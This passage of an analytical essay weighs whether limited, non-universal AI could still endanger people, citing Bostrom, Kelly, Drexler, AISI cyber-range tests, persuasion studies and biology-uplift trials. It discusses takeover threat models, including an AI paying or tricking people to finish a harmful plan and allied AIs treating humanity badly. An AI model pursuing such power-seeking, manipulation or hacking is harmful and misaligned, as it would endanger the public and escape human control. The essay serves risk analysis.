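*Limits to Learning* defends a position close to Chollet's. It draws on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which attributes human achievements mainly to culture. The essay concludes that people and chimpanzees hardly differ in individual intelligence, but that people have a strong urge to imitate, which lets them keep what earlier generations found by trial and error. It says that the right existing ideas just happened to combine in Einstein's brain. A commenter agrees that Einstein needed the physics of his time, but replies that not every graduate with the same education could have done what he did.

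The essay applies the same reasoning to machines through *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's predictions improve as it gets larger and trains on more data. If the data stay the same, each increase in size helps less than the last. The essay therefore treats data as the real limit, and it explains well why AlphaGo Zero seemed to escape it. Self-play gave the program as much data as it could use, whereas people have to gather data about the real world by trying things, and most attempts fail.

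This is the strongest argument for a limit that people and machines share, and the limit can matter in practice, as when a business keeps its records private. But it isn't fixed. Scaling laws describe particular methods of training, and, as Griffiths explains, a learner whose assumptions fit the world better needs less data. A shortage of data also doesn't explain why the ceiling for machines would be near the human level. A company can train a model on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and thousands of copies of the model can try different things and pool the results.

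*Limits to Learning* accepts much of this. It says that one machine can't gain enough experience alone, but that a group of AIs could develop their own culture, and that copying makes such groups easy to enlarge. If so, the need for culture limits what a lone AI can do, but not necessarily what a group could do.

### What evidence could settle

No experiment can show whether intelligence resides in brains or in civilisation, because people need both, but several narrower questions are easier to answer. Companies could measure what share of their time researchers spend waiting for results, and whether that share falls when AI systems take over the thinking. They could also test whether models that practise on tasks with checkable answers get better at tasks without them. Independent experts would have to judge the results, which could take years in business or medicine.

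A more direct test would separate the effect of the learner's brain from that of its culture. Researchers could train several models only on writing from before 1905, when Einstein published special relativity, and ask them to explain the experiments that puzzled physicists at the time. If a larger model found the theory and a smaller one trained on the same text did not, the better brain would explain the difference. If both failed until researchers gave them results from later experiments, lack of data would seem to be the limit. The test would be hard to run well because far less text survives from before 1905 than today's models train on, so a failure might only mean that the models had too little training text.

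## Would an AI that is not universal still be dangerous?

People can ask what a machine could do to them without first settling where intelligence comes from. Tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, survive conditions that would kill any human. Yet *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* points out that people could clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they wanted to. Tardigrades could never do the same to people. Neither animal thrives everywhere, but people would win because they are better at the few things that decide this contest.

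The weak conclusion implies that every machine does badly at some problems. That protects people only if harming them requires solving one of those problems. The "organic lunches" essay argues that the list of problems "trivial to an AI but insurmountable to us" needn't be long to be worrying. But the danger also depends on which problems are on the list. Chess programs that can beat everyone aren't a threat, because winning at chess gives a machine no power over anything else.

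### How many skills would it need?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six tasks that could give an AI decisive power: improving its own intelligence, producing wealth, developing technology, planning strategy, hacking, and manipulating people. Weapons design and most scientific research come under developing technology. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by the engineer K. Eric Drexler for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Bostrom credits an AI with a "superpower" at one of these tasks only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. An AI could be far better at hacking than anyone is today and still lack a hacking superpower, if other people had AIs about as good.

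A machine would have to beat the combined abilities of civilisation to take over the world, but lesser harms require much less. To rob a bank, for example, it would only need to beat the bank's security.

The number of skills needed depends on the plan. Some harms need only hacking. Others need several skills, and then one weak skill can spoil the whole plan. Suppose a plan has three independent stages, and an AI has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the first two but only 10 per cent at the third. Its overall chance is

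$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.08$$

If it can pay or trick somebody into doing the third stage, with an 80 per cent chance of success, the overall chance rises to about 65 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a machine could use other people's skills, much as a head of state can start a war without knowing how to fly a bomber. A gap in the machine's abilities protects people only if it can't get outside help to fill it.

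### Thinking takes minutes, experiments take years

Kelly has a better objection than the one from trade-offs. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". He mocks a scenario in which the AI designs new proteins within hours, orders them from laboratories by email, and has working nanotechnology within days. He attributes such scenarios to *thinkism*, his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his view, science also needs experiments, prototypes and failures, which take calendar time.

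Kelly argued in 2017 that running experiments in simulation would not free an AI from the pace of real-world testing. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and somebody then has to check in the real world, at its normal speed, that the missing part didn't matter. He thinks a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

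*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's first essay, lists four ways to get results sooner: run each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many at once, and choose better ones. For example, one laboratory robot tests 1,536 compounds at a time.

Running experiments in parallel saves time only when they don't depend on one another's results. A thousand week-long experiments would take 19 years one after another, but ten weeks if researchers could run them in ten rounds of a hundred. But a study that follows patients for five years takes five years however many patients it has, so Kelly is right about much of medicine.

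*Think Twice* uses the hot-air balloon to illustrate the value of better choices. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make one, but the first well-documented flights took place in 1783. If so, people lacked the idea rather than the results of some slow experiment. This is a good counterexample to the claim that thinking is only a small part of progress. However, it can't show how many such ideas remain undiscovered, because we recognise missed inventions only after somebody has made them.

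The essay's other main example, the burst of invention in the Second World War, partly supports Kelly. Radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers all arrived or matured within six years, but governments used enormous amounts of money, labour and material to develop them. An AI would have to obtain such resources before it could do the same.

Kelly's objection is about speed, and he accepts that AI would accelerate discovery. It is a strong argument against a catastrophe the day after someone switches on a clever machine, but a much weaker one against a catastrophe ten years later. It also applies to some dangerous tasks more than others. An attempt to break into a computer may succeed or fail within seconds. Persuading someone takes as long as a conversation, but a machine can hold thousands of conversations at once. Designing a new weapon usually requires building and testing things,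 which takes time.

People would also help remove the delay. They want AI systems that solve practical problems, according to the "organic lunches" essay, so they will give those systems data and ways to act on the world. Kelly himself agrees that engineers should try to make AI friendly, and he compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which is unlikely but worth some preparation.

### Could specialists protect us?

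Hoel expects specialists to outcompete any generalist. If he is right, people could counter a dangerous general AI with narrower machines that are better at each thing it tries. The record of specialised and general systems so far is mixed, but even if specialists always won at their own tasks, people would still need to know which ones to build and have them running in time. The "organic lunches" essay doubts that people could do this, because they might not understand what the general AI was planning. It adds that a sufficiently capable generalist would be better than people at building specialists and combining their results.

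A specialised AI could also harm people. For example, a program that could only break into computers would be dangerous in the hands of criminals. Hoel predicts which kind of machine would win a competition between machines, but people could lose to either kind.

A reader commenting on the essay gives a better version of the argument. If many AIs exist at about the same level, those that share ideas and experiments will pull ahead of those that don't. Any AI that turned on the world would then face a much stronger alliance. The essay's author replies that cooperation would last only until one member found a way to exploit the others. The reader disagrees, since groups that punish cheats can outcompete them. The reader may well be right, but the author's second objection is harder to answer. Millions of cooperating people can still persecute a minority, so an alliance of AIs could be stable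 and treat humanity badly.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler questions whether anyone needs to build a single, all-purpose agent. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each of which does a bounded job and stops. A translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, because that knowledge improves its translations, but it would only translate text and would have no use for money or power. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover every task people wanted done. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*, and it would be general even though no single system in it could do everything.

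This picture is consistent with the weak conclusion, but Drexler recognises that it still leaves plenty of danger. He warns that people could use the services to build dangerous agents or to do deliberate harm. Companies could use them to make products that please customers but harm them. Connected services might also start to behave like an agent, though nobody intended it.

The last risk comes from combining narrow systems, which is how Drexler expects engineers to build broad ones. They already do this in self-driving cars, which combine vision with planning. A criminal could connect a service that finds flaws in software, one that writes convincing messages and one that makes plans. The combination would be dangerous in a way that none of the three is alone, so a limit on what each part can do isn't a limit on what they can do together.

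Drexler's main reassurance is that defenders could prepare before anyone built a dangerous agent. They could use powerful AI services to rehearse attacks and design defences, then give the defences far more resources than any attacker could have. He notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security. Such proofs are valuable, but they don't stop an attacker from talking an employee into handing over a password. The plan also depends on governments and companies preparing early and on a large scale, and Drexler admits that it raises more questions than he can answer.

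He also thinks competition gives leaders little reason to let machines make strategic decisions. Speed matters less in strategy than on a battlefield, and people can evaluate a machine's advice before they act on it. This is plausible as long as they can tell good advice from bad. Go players often can't tell why a program's move is better than theirs, and a general advised by a machine that plans much better than he does might have the same problem.

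### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best evidence on hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles, a kind no model could solve before April 2025.

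In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos was better at this test than the older one. If both versions had the same chance of finishing, about 45 per cent, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 would still appear about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had managed before.

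These tests were easier than a real attack. They started after the attacker had got into the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. They also had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The results therefore show what the models could do to a poorly defended network, but not how they would do against a well-defended one. In response, AISI started building harder tests with active defences, The Decoder reports.

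According to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics also argue that the launch of GPT-5.5 didn't cause a catastrophe, even though it matches Mythos Preview on many hacking tests. This counts against the most alarming predictions. But a model can be dangerous without causing a disaster soon after its launch, because its maker may restrict what it will do, defenders may use similar models to repair their software first, and few of its users want to attack anyone. Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to start a programme costing more than $100 million to secure critical software.

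The models that took over a simulated company are general ones that also write essays and answer medical questions. They are clearly not universal, and they did not need to be for this task.

### Champions of persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

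The donations are the more telling result, because people can say they have changed their minds without meaning it, but donating costs them money. The finding also bears directly on the strong conclusion, since machines did better than skilled people at one of the tasks that give power. But it doesn't show that an AI could talk anyone into anything, because giving to a charity is a small and respectable act. Someone asked to betray an employer or start a war has far more reason to refuse, and more time to ask others for advice.

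### Novices in the laboratory

Biology offers the best evidence for the sceptics. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. AI made no significant difference on the main measure. Kelly would predict this, because a novice with excellent advice still has to carry out delicate procedures by hand.

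However, a trial of this size could miss a benefit that matters. Suppose it had two equal groups and 10 per cent of the unaided novices succeeded. The success rate with AI would then have to be about 27 per cent for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The trial would probably miss a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, even though that would mean one and a half times as many successes.

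AISI had reached a more worrying result in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI models as with only the internet. The risk depends on the starting rate, since a fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2 to 10 per cent or from 15 to 75. The two findings are compatible, because a language model can write a plan but can't do the laboratory work. Transformer also reports that novices in AISI's internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with help, which is harder to reconcile with the trial.

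Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026, so Hong and colleagues' result may already be out of date. Their trial also tested only beginners. A trained biologist already has the manual skill that the novices lacked, and might gain much more from a better plan.
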